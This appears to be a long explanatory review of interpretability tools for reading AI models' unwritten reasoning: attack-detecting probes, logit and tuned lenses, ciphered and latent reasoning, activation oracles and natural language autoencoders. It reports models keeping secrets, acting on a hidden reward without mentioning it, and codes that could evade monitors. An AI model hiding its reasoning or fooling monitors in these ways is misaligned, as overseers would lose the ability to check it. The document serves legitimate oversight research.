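Taking the highest token score avoids this, but a very long prompt has hundreds of thousands of tokens, and any one of them can cause a false alarm. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 43.97% of the harmless long prompts. The chosen probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest result, so a single odd token has less influence. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the harmless prompts. Training on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much as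 training on short ones.

The chosen probe still misses many disguised attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as parts of a story, the probe missed 42.46% of them and Flash missed 20.65%. The probe also missed 26.25% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, about twice as many as Flash. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

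## Can reasoning that a model does not write down be read with simple tools?

Researchers use a probe to detect something they have specified in advance, such as a lie. To learn how a model reached an answer, people usually start with its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The chain of thought becomes less useful as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

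Models seem to be doing more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Few organisations have access to Mythos, but the widely available Fable 5.2 shares the same underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Lindsey also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so people who read it are less likely to catch problems. Neither finding shows that a model is hiding anything, since a model may leave reasoning out because it can solve the problem without writing it down.

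Anthropic was already treating unwritten reasoning as a safety matter. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists opaque reasoning and secret keeping among the relevant capabilities. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes a later Anthropic definition that counts scheming as misalignment even if it happens within a single forward pass and the output looks harmless.

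A forward pass is one trip through the model's layers, and it produces one token. A model with 80 layers can therefore do only 80 layers' worth of sequential work before it produces a token. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the next pass can start from that result.

Reasoning would also be hard to read if a model wrote its chain of thought in a code or private jargon, or if it used latent reasoning. In latent reasoning, a model feeds its own activations back in as input instead of writing tokens, so it can work for many passes and leave no text. Developers have a reason to want this, since activations can carry more information than tokens. One token from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, while an activation in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers and takes up 24,576 bits at 32 bits each. No model could use all of that space, but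 even a small part of it would hold far more than a token.

### The logit lens

A simple way to look for an unwritten step is to find out which word each layer would produce if the model stopped there. A blogger called nostalgebraist described this method in 2020 and named it the logit lens. For the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, it computes

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

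We first rescale the activation as the model does after its last layer (norm). We then take the dot product of the result with each token's vector, which is a row of $W_U$, to get a score called a logit. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. At the last layer, this reproduces the model's own prediction. It may also work at earlier layers because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a word's vector may already be detectable before the model has finished.

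Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The capital of the state where Rachel Carson was born is". The answer is Harrisburg, and the natural way to find it is to first identify the state as Pennsylvania, which the model never writes. In a toy model with three numbers per activation and a vocabulary of three tokens, let the vector for "Pennsylvania" be (1, 0, 0), the one for "Harrisburg" (0, 1, 0) and the one for "the" (0, 0, 1). Without the rescaling, the lens might give these probabilities at the last token of the prompt.

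| Layer | Activation | "Pennsylvania" | "Harrisburg" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | (0.5, 0.2, 1.5) | 22% | 17% | 61% |
| 40 | (3, 1, 0.5) | 82% | 11% | 7% |
| 60 | (1.5, 4, 0.5) | 7% | 90% | 3% |

At layer 40 the three scores are 3, 1 and 0.5. Raising $e$ to these powers gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1.6, and 20.1 is 82% of their total. The top guess changes from a filler word to the intermediate step and then to the answer.

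The method needs no labels or training, and nobody has to suspect beforehand that the model is representing Pennsylvania. But it gives evidence only that the concept is present, not that the model uses it to reach the answer. "Pennsylvania" might score highly because the model associates the state with Carson, and the model might arrive at "Harrisburg" some other way.

### The tuned lens

Early layers are often hard to read this way, because later layers may still shift, rotate or rescale their activations. In the toy model, "the" might rank first at layer 20 only because every activation at that layer has an extra 1.5 in the third position, which later layers subtract.

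The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns a correction for each layer:

$$p^{\text{tuned}}_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can rotate and stretch the activation, and the vector $b_\ell$ can shift it. To find them, researchers run the model on ordinary text, keep its weights fixed, and minimise the average of

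$$\sum_t p_L(t)\,\log\frac{p_L(t)}{p^{\text{tuned}}_\ell(t)}$$

where $t$ runs over the vocabulary and $p_L$ is the model's final prediction. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. In the toy model, a correction with $b_{20}$ = (0, 0, −1.5) that otherwise changes nothing turns the activation at layer 20 into (0.5, 0.2, 0). "Pennsylvania" is then the top guess, at 43%.

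This training can hide unwritten steps because it rewards the lens for predicting "Harrisburg", the word the model ends up writing. If activations that point towards a state usually come before the name of its capital, the correction can learn to turn one into the other, and "Pennsylvania" disappears from the readout. The plain logit lens can't do this because it has no trained correction. A lens that predicts the output more accurately may therefore reveal less about the steps that led to it.

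### Reasoning in code

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that GPT-5 sometimes used words such as "marinade" in its chain of thought for no clear reason. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) built a model that writes its whole chain of thought in a cipher, to test whether the logit lens could decode reasoning that is much harder to read.

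The cipher was ROT-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". None of the open models the researchers tried could reason in ROT-13 on request, so they fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, to do it. They collected the model's responses to ordinary prompts, converted the reasoning into ROT-13, left the final answers in English, and trained the model on about 85,500 of these examples.

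The test had 50 questions like the one about Carson, each asking for the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died. The model had to identify the person and then the state. In its encoded reasoning it got the person right 73.5% of the time and the state 83.7% of the time, so it could still reason in the cipher.

For each encoded word, Fang and Marks measured the probability the logit lens gave to the corresponding English word. This probability peaked around layer 58 of 80. The logit lens therefore detected the English word in the activations of the later middle layers while the model was writing the encoded one.

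They then tried to recover whole passages without using the cipher or the original model. They recorded the lens's top guess at each token, leaving out repeats. Llama-8B, a small language model, turned the list into a readable paragraph, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded how closely the paragraph matched the true reasoning in plain English. Guesses from layer 58 scored much higher than guesses from layer 40. Averaging over layers 54 to 62 hardly helped, but keeping only the confident guesses from layer 58 clearly improved the score.

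Fang and Marks included two baselines. In one, the grader compared the reasoning from two randomly chosen questions, which shows how much credit a paragraph gets just for being on a similar topic. In the other, the grader received the encoded text itself.

Neither baseline measures what the small model may have added from its own knowledge. If the lens yields "Clinton" and "Springfield", a language model can fill in Illinois, and the grader will count it as recovered. It would help to know how well the small model does on the same words without the key ones. The layer-by-layer result is the stronger of the two because it didn't use a second model.

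It is unclear how closely a cipher like this resembles the real danger, because every step was still written out and anyone who recognised ROT-13 could have read it without examining the model's activations. Fang and Marks also point out that their light fine-tuning, on translations of the model's own reasoning, may have favoured a solution that left most of the original activations unchanged. The model probably found it easiest to keep reasoning in English and encode each word late in its computation. A code that emerged through reinforcement learning might have no English version in the activations.

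### Reasoning in vectors

*Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, by Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, studies a model that can reason in vectors instead of written text. The model is built on Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, using a method called CODI. When it reasons in vectors, it takes six latent steps, feeding the vector from each step back in as the next input, and then answers.

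CODI trains one model to solve problems both with written reasoning, copied from a stronger model such as GPT-4o, and with latent vectors only. Training also makes the model's activations when it answers in the latent mode more like those in the written mode.

It was unclear whether the vectors helped the model answer. Earlier comparisons had used a separate model trained only on direct answers, so the CODI model might have done better because it had also trained on written reasoning. Cywinski and colleagues instead trained a single model that could answer directly, after writing out its reasoning, or after reasoning in vectors. The table gives its accuracy on three sets of arithmetic word problems and one set of common-sense questions.

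| Test | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Reasoning in vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (arithmetic) | 36.7% | 42.1% | 41.6% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 67.8% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 45.8% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.2% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The vectors helped with arithmetic, and about as much as writing did.

To see what the vectors contained, the researchers filled 20 templates with numbers from 1 to 10 to make 1,000 three-step problems. In one, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, then each member recruits 2 others. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed the 8 clearly at the third latent vector and the 16 at the fifth. Across the set, the intermediate values had high probability even on problems that the model got wrong. The 24 did not appear, which fits the training, since the written examples left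 out the final step. Most of the lens's other outputs had low probability and made little sense.

Cywinski and colleagues then used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with one from another, to check whether the model used these values. Accuracy stayed the same when they replaced the third or fifth vector with an average from other problems with the same intermediate value, but fell notably when the average came from problems with different values. Neither replacement affected accuracy at the other positions, and replacing the last two vectors with random ones didn't lower it either.

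A drop in accuracy might mean only that the replacement had disrupted the model, so the researchers also replaced the fifth vector with one for a chosen value and counted how often the model gave the answer that this value implied. The model almost never gave that answer without patching. Patching in the chosen vector made it do so much more often, and much more often than a random vector did, though still in a minority of cases. This is good evidence that the vector holds a value the model goes on to use. The researchers also mention linear probes among the tools that worked, but this evidence comes from the patching.

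Another experiment measured how much of the reasoning the latent vectors held. The team averaged the prompt's activations over 50 versions of each problem with different numbers, which blurred the numbers but kept the problem's structure. Accuracy fell from 55% to almost zero. Putting the original latent vectors back raised it to about 20%, and vectors averaged from other problems with the same intermediate values did just as well. Vectors with the wrong intermediate values didn't help.

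The intermediate values account for nearly everything useful in the vectors, but the vectors account for less than half of the model's normal accuracy. The rest of the accuracy depends on the prompt's activations. Cywinski and colleagues saw signs that the model had partly worked out the intermediate results, and even the answer, while reading the question. Someone who monitored only the vectors, where the model is supposed to do its reasoning, would have missed this.

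The work was a short research sprint on one small model. However, the team notes that another group independently got largely consistent results on GPT-2 small with a different set-up.

### A workspace for concepts that have words

Neither of these models is much like the ones people use every day. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of Claude, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to the one-sentence summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which relays Anthropic's research feed, Claude has a small, privileged set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing.

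The title borrows from a theory in psychology, which holds that most of what a brain does runs in parallel and outside awareness. According to the theory, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where many processes can use it, and this is the information a person can put into words. The comparison is about how information flows, so it can hold whether or not a model is conscious.

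The Anthropic team introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read out these concepts. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later list changes per small change in each number in an earlier list. If raising the first number at layer 40 by 0.01 raises the second number in a later list by 0.02, the table's entry for that pair is 2. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map for each layer. Like the tuned lens, the map translates a middle layer into words, but it comes from measuring what the activations influence rather than from training to guess the final word, so it should be less likely to skip "Pennsylvania".

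The averaging also causes a problem, because some positions give very noisy tables that corrupt the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version, the J++ lens, that sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each cluster and combines the tables with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also traces influence back through the layers differently, using a method from an earlier variant called the R-lens, and filters out spurious words afterwards. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens. They caution that the result is preliminary.

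If Claude does its multi-step reasoning with the small set of reportable concepts in its workspace, a monitor that translates internal activity into words could follow much of that reasoning, even when the model writes none of it down. The monitor would miss the automatic processing, which makes up the larger share of the computation. A bad habit that a model has learned thoroughly may run without entering the workspace, much as a fluent speaker applies grammar without thinking of the rules.

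### Whether the results carry over

The main reason for doubt is that both models built for these tests learned to reason from text. The ROT-13 model learned from translations of English reasoning, and CODI trains its vectors alongside a written chain of thought, so words probably left some trace in both. Cywinski and colleagues say that a model trained purely by reinforcement learning, with no written reasoning to imitate, might develop representations that the logit lens can't read.

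Developers would adopt latent reasoning of any kind because a vector can hold information that a word can't, and that information is lost when a lens turns the vector back into a word. The accuracy table suggests that the CODI model made little use of this extra capacity, since it did about as well reasoning in vectors as in writing. Its vectors may have been readable because they held little more than the text would have. A model that did far better in vectors than in words would be a much harder and more relevant test.

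The tasks also suited the lens, which can only show words in the model's vocabulary. Every intermediate result in the arithmetic problems was a small whole number, and every one in the ROT-13 questions was a person or a state, so all of them had names. The lens would have shown nothing useful for the model that learned modular addition through Fourier transforms, because that model's vocabulary had no words for the steps of its calculation.

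Even when every concept has a word, a list of words doesn't show how the concepts are related. "Tell", "user" and "truth" could come from a plan to tell the user the truth or from a plan not to. Fang and Marks needed a second model to turn their list into sentences, and any such model has to guess at the connections. Trained translators instead write whole descriptions of an activation. One example is the natural language autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

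There is some evidence on the other side. Fang and Marks connect their result with 2024 work on multilingual models, whose middle layers tend to represent text in any language in a form close to the model's dominant language, usually English. This form came from ordinary training on text, which current language models also go through before any reinforcement learning. Size alone doesn't seem to remove it, since the ROT-13 model had 70 billion parameters. The workspace study also found concepts linked to words in Claude, which Anthropic trained for general use and not to make a lens work.

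How reassuring this is depends on the kind of unwritten reasoning. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 solves problems without putting the reasoning into its chain of thought, and the workspace result comes from the same family of models, so it is reasonable to expect word-based lenses to show some of the missing steps. The arithmetic experiments are only weak evidence about a future model that learns to reason in vectors by trial and error, because they did not include that kind of training.

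A positive reading is more informative than a blank one. If a lens shows "Pennsylvania", a researcher can patch in a different U.S. state and see whether the model names a different capital. If the lens shows only filler words, the model may have skipped the step, or it may have represented the step in a form that doesn't correspond to a word.

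## Can a second model translate activations into plain language?

A language model trained to read activations can write a whole sentence about them, such as "the assistant is pretending to be a pirate", whereas a lens gives only a list of words. Training such a model is hard because nobody can look at an activation and write the correct description. Researchers have found several ways around this.

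### Questions with known answers

The first attempts involved no training. Researchers took an activation from a model, put it into a copy of that model in place of a word in the prompt, and let the copy continue writing. This was unreliable because the copy's first layer normally receives word vectors, which are quite different from middle-layer activations. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026; first version 2024) trained the copy to handle these activations.

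Their decoder receives activations from layer 15 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, together with a question in ordinary English, and writes an answer. To get examples with known answers, they gave the Llama model an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate", followed by an unrelated question such as "What color is the sky?" OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote the instructions and conversations, as well as questions about them and the answers, for instance that the assistant will speak like a pirate. This produced 16,732 examples.

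The decoder could succeed just by reading the word "pirate" from the instruction's activations, so Pan and colleagues sometimes gave it only the activations from the question about the sky. The task is still possible because attention has already carried information about the instruction into those later tokens.

The "correct" answers describe what the researchers told the model to do, so they are wrong whenever the model ignores its instructions. To make this less likely, Pan and colleagues worded the instructions more forcefully and had a more capable model write some of the conversations.

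In the main test, the Llama model played a famous person or fictional character named in a hidden system prompt. The decoder saw only activations from the user's side of the conversation, while GPT-4 read the whole conversation, including the replies. The decoder identified the persona more often, by 2.7 percentage points on a mixed list and 18.7 points on a list of scientists. In one case the model was playing Claude Shannon and hinted that he had been a codebreaker, which also fits Alan Turing, but the decoder correctly identified Shannon. The larger gap may overstate the decoder's advantage, because the question for the scientists asked for "the assistant's most famous discovery", which reveals part of the answer.

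### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a decoder with much broader training. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) aimed to train a single model to answer almost any question about activations, including kinds of questions not included in its training.

The oracle is a copy of the target model with a trained low-rank adapter. Its prompt contains one placeholder token for each activation, then the question. If $h$ is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and $v$ is the activation from the target model, the oracle continues with

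$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Suppose $h$ = (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v$ = (0, 200). Then $h'$ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The oracle receives the direction of $v$ but not its length, so it can take activations from different layers without adjustment.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. The first kind came from the LatentQA dataset. The second came from seven existing classification datasets, which they turned into yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?" For the third, the oracle received activations from a stretch of text and predicted up to 20 tokens just before or after it. This task needs no labels and can use any text, because the text supplies the answer.

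Later oracles are trained on a similar mixture of tasks. The one in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its training was 37.5% predicting nearby text, 37.5% answering questions about the user, and 25% predicting what the model would write next.

The hardest tests used models fine-tuned to keep a secret. In one test, the models gave hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The word did not appear in the prompt, so the oracle could not find it by reconstructing the text. The oracle had also trained only on activations from the model before fine-tuning. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another test, the model followed encoded instructions that it would not reveal, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier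 tool.

Simple black-box methods also did well. The best one started the user's next message with words like "The secret is" and let the model finish the sentence. The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks but did worse on the third.

### Predictive concept decoders

An oracle's answer doesn't show which part of the activation led to it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, December 2025), published the same month as *Activation Oracles*, proposed a design that makes this easier to check.

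An encoder reduces each activation to 16 concepts from a learned dictionary of 32,768. A decoder, again a copy of the target model with an adapter, receives only these concepts and a question. The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to pick concepts that are useful for many questions.

Huang and colleagues train the decoder in two stages. In the first, they cut passages of web text into three parts of 16 tokens each. The target model reads the first two parts, the encoder compresses the activations from the middle part, and the decoder is trained to predict the last part. As with the oracles, the answers come from the text. In the second stage, they freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what the target model assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. These labels come from the target model's behaviour, and the dataset includes only conversations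 in which its answers to several questions fitted the same assumption.

With enough training on web text, the decoder answered questions about gender and age, two attributes left out of training, as well as a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations. On some more complex tasks, the compression lost important information.

People can inspect the concepts to check the decoder's answers. When the target model refused harmful requests, it typically mentioned the user's safety, but the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability. Huang and colleagues checked the dictionary and found that concepts related to liability were active. This supports the decoder's answer but doesn't show that liability caused the refusal, and they present such uses as speculative. The concepts aren't always so clear. When the model took a user to be male, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and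 "Luis".

### Natural language autoencoders

To use an oracle, you have to know what to ask, which is often a problem for developers who have noticed strange behaviour but don't know the cause. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced NLAs in May 2026, starting from the idea that a good description of an activation should contain enough information to rebuild it.

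An NLA consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer has the same architecture as the target model and receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces one token in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes an explanation $z$, which is a few short paragraphs long. The reconstructor consists of the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from. Its only input is the explanation, and a learned linear map turns its final activation into an estimate of the original activation.

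Training minimises the average squared distance between each activation $h$ and the reconstructor's guess $\hat h(z)$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h(z)\|_2^2$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|_2^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

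The verbalizer and reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation as input, so at first it writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The researchers cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to produce this list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3–0.4.

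The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and each gets a reward equal to its negative reconstruction error. If one has an error of 0.1 and another 0.3, training makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like the first. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to reconstruct activations more accurately from these explanations. The verbalizer is also penalized for drifting too far from its earlier writing. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

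These methods take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 90 hours on the newer H200. Each explanation also takes about 500 tokens to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens, so an NLA can't replace a probe that monitors all of a model's traffic.

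### What the loss does not ask for

The loss only compares the reconstructed activation with the original, so it doesn't measure whether the explanation is true or readable. The verbalizer could write false sentences or gibberish, and the loss would be just as low as long as the reconstructor could turn them back into the right activation. In early runs without the warm start, some NLAs ended up writing garbled text while their FVE went up.

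Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether the text describes it correctly. Similarly, "the man in the blue coat" can pick out the right person in a crowd even if his coat is green.

If the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a hidden code in the exact wording, rewriting the explanation should destroy it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow during training. Condensing explanations to two or three sentences, or removing contradictions, lowered the FVE much more, but those changes also remove information. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an unrelated model reword the explanations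 from a publicly released NLA. Rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards the reconstruction for a different activation.

These tests are good evidence against codes that depend on particular words, but weaker evidence against codes in which the false statements themselves carry the information, because a faithful paraphrase or translation repeats the false statement. The blog post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that such codes are possible. It describes an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B that began training from deliberately implausible statements. This NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as one with a normal warm start, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

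In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes in small models trained on artificial stories, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false statements. When Dingeto replaced it with a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements still affected it. This test would be useful for the Claude NLAs because it can detect codes that survive a paraphrase.

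The warm start seems to keep the explanations sensible, because it trains the verbalizer to write plausible summaries and reinforcement learning puts little pressure on it to stop. No one knows whether this would hold under much longer training, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough optimisation would probably produce a hidden code eventually.

Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee much better descriptions. Scores on five tests with known answers rose during training for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved only from 83% to 86%, which may be because the activation didn't contain the missing information or because the test is noisy. This NLA also had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests, though the models differ too much for a clean comparison.

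### Editing an explanation

The reconstructor turns text into activations, so researchers can edit an explanation and test whether the corresponding change in the activation alters what the model does. They reconstruct an activation from the original text and another from the edited text, then use the difference as a steering vector.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. In the explanation, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then steered the model at that token alone, using the difference between the two versions. When the steering was strong enough, the "rabbit" endings disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The steering worked only about half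 the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the vector may have made that word more likely whether or not the model was planning a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations from the end of the formula and steered the model at that token. It then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random vector. The edit had not mentioned odd numbers or any particular answer.

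This is the better evidence that explanations can capture something the model uses. However, the behaviour depended on details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Both experiments also test only the part of the explanation that someone chose to edit, so its other claims could still be false.

### Confabulation

Many of the specific claims in the explanations are false. A claim that is wrong or that the activation doesn't support is called a confabulation. For example, the explanations of the couplet quoted earlier lines that did not exist.

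To see which claims are more reliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check explanations against the model's input text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a passage on the history of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the NLA's explanation was right about the subject but wrong that the text cited a particular chronicle, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok. Most false claims were similarly related to the text. True claims were also more likely to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, so the researchers trust repeated themes more than single details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training.

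The verbalizer may confabulate details partly because the activation doesn't contain them. Dingeto tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, whose reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing 1,517 specific claims one at a time with false alternatives made the reconstruction noticeably worse in only about 2% of cases. The test misses many claims that matter, so 2% is a lower bound. But a separate probe was also about three times worse at recovering specific facts from the activations than at recovering the general subject. The verbalizer learned from summaries full of names and quotations, so it may supply them even when the activation contains only the gist.

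This also limits the reconstructor's use as a fact-checker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. Denamganaï's results are similar. Reconstructions from an activation's own explanation were closer to it than reconstructions from other activations' explanations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, the original gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time. That test had just 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, so the difference from 50% could be chance. Denamganaï also assumed that the original explanations were true. If some already contained confabulations, the test was harder than intended.

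As a remedy, Dingeto proposes training the target model so that chosen kinds of content stay easy to read from its activations, then checking explanations with a separate probe. In Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. The method works only for content chosen in advance, and a developer would have to alter the model that people use.

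### Reading the activation or guessing the text

An explanation can also be accurate without revealing anything new. A verbalizer or oracle that recovers what the prompt said can answer many questions from its own general knowledge. Pan and colleagues asked their decoder about people and places mentioned in a text, such as which sport LeBron James plays, and it beat linear probes by an average of 32.2 percentage points. But the decoder could have recovered only James's name from the activations and supplied the sport from its own knowledge.

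*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared methods that read activations with a language model that saw only the input text. On one group of datasets common in this research, the text-only model did as well or better, so those datasets can't show that a method reveals anything about the model's own processing. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes of the released Qwen3 oracles to the same problem, which it calls text inversion. The oracles spent much of their training predicting nearby tokens, so they can answer by recovering text from the activations and paraphrasing it.

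Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, describe a system that reconstructs the source text from an activation as an explicit step, then has a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction. It recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and 9.3 points more of the details than the best alternative. Errors should be easier to catch because anyone can read the reconstructed text, but a method designed to recover the text seems poorly suited to finding thoughts that the text doesn't contain.

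A fairer test needs an answer that researchers know but the text doesn't state, as with the secret words. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave NLAs activations that no text had produced. They made these by adding and subtracting other activations, as in the "king" and "queen" example. The explanations mostly named the word that completes the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted word.

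*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes several further tests. In one, a Qwen model has to look up a record with a broken tool and sometimes makes up the result without admitting it. A language model then judges whether the NLA's explanations describe the result as made up. The scores vary so much between training runs that the paper doesn't use this test to compare NLAs. In another test, the model has to answer a maths problem immediately with a number, so it has to do any working internally.

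Open-weight NLAs have done poorly on this kind of maths. On school competition problems, explanations for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B often contained the model's answer, but it was mixed in with other numbers and little marked it as the answer. Some explanations mentioned a sensible method or an intermediate result. When Gemma found the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the explanation included the formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer, 2. Few explanations were that coherent, even on the easiest problems, and the explanations almost never showed why the model got a problem wrong.

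Even the good explanations are ambiguous, because a verbalizer that recovers roughly what the problem was and what the answer will be could make up the steps in between. This is easier when the answer is correct. The models also got most of the harder problems wrong, so there may have been little reasoning to report. The results apply more to the released NLAs than to Anthropic's own, which nobody outside the company can test.

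### When an oracle is wrong or leaves something out

A question directs an oracle to relevant information, but it also suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalizers into oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. They find an oracle's inventions harder to recognise than an NLA's because the oracle's are tailored to the question.

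The Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and made things up when pressed for specifics. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, cite tests in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. Better training has helped somewhat. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trained on text that the target model wrote and supplied activations from more layers. They report that the oracle became substantially easier to use, but what it can detect improved only marginally.

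An unreliable oracle would still be useful if its confidence showed which answers to trust. If it were well calibrated, the answers it gave with 80% confidence would be right 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues tested the calibration of four oracles on the secret-word task, where 17% to 65% of the oracles' answers were correct.

Asking an oracle to give its confidence as a number was not useful. For a Qwen model that was hiding the word "blue", the oracle gave 100% confidence for both a correct answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better, giving 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one.

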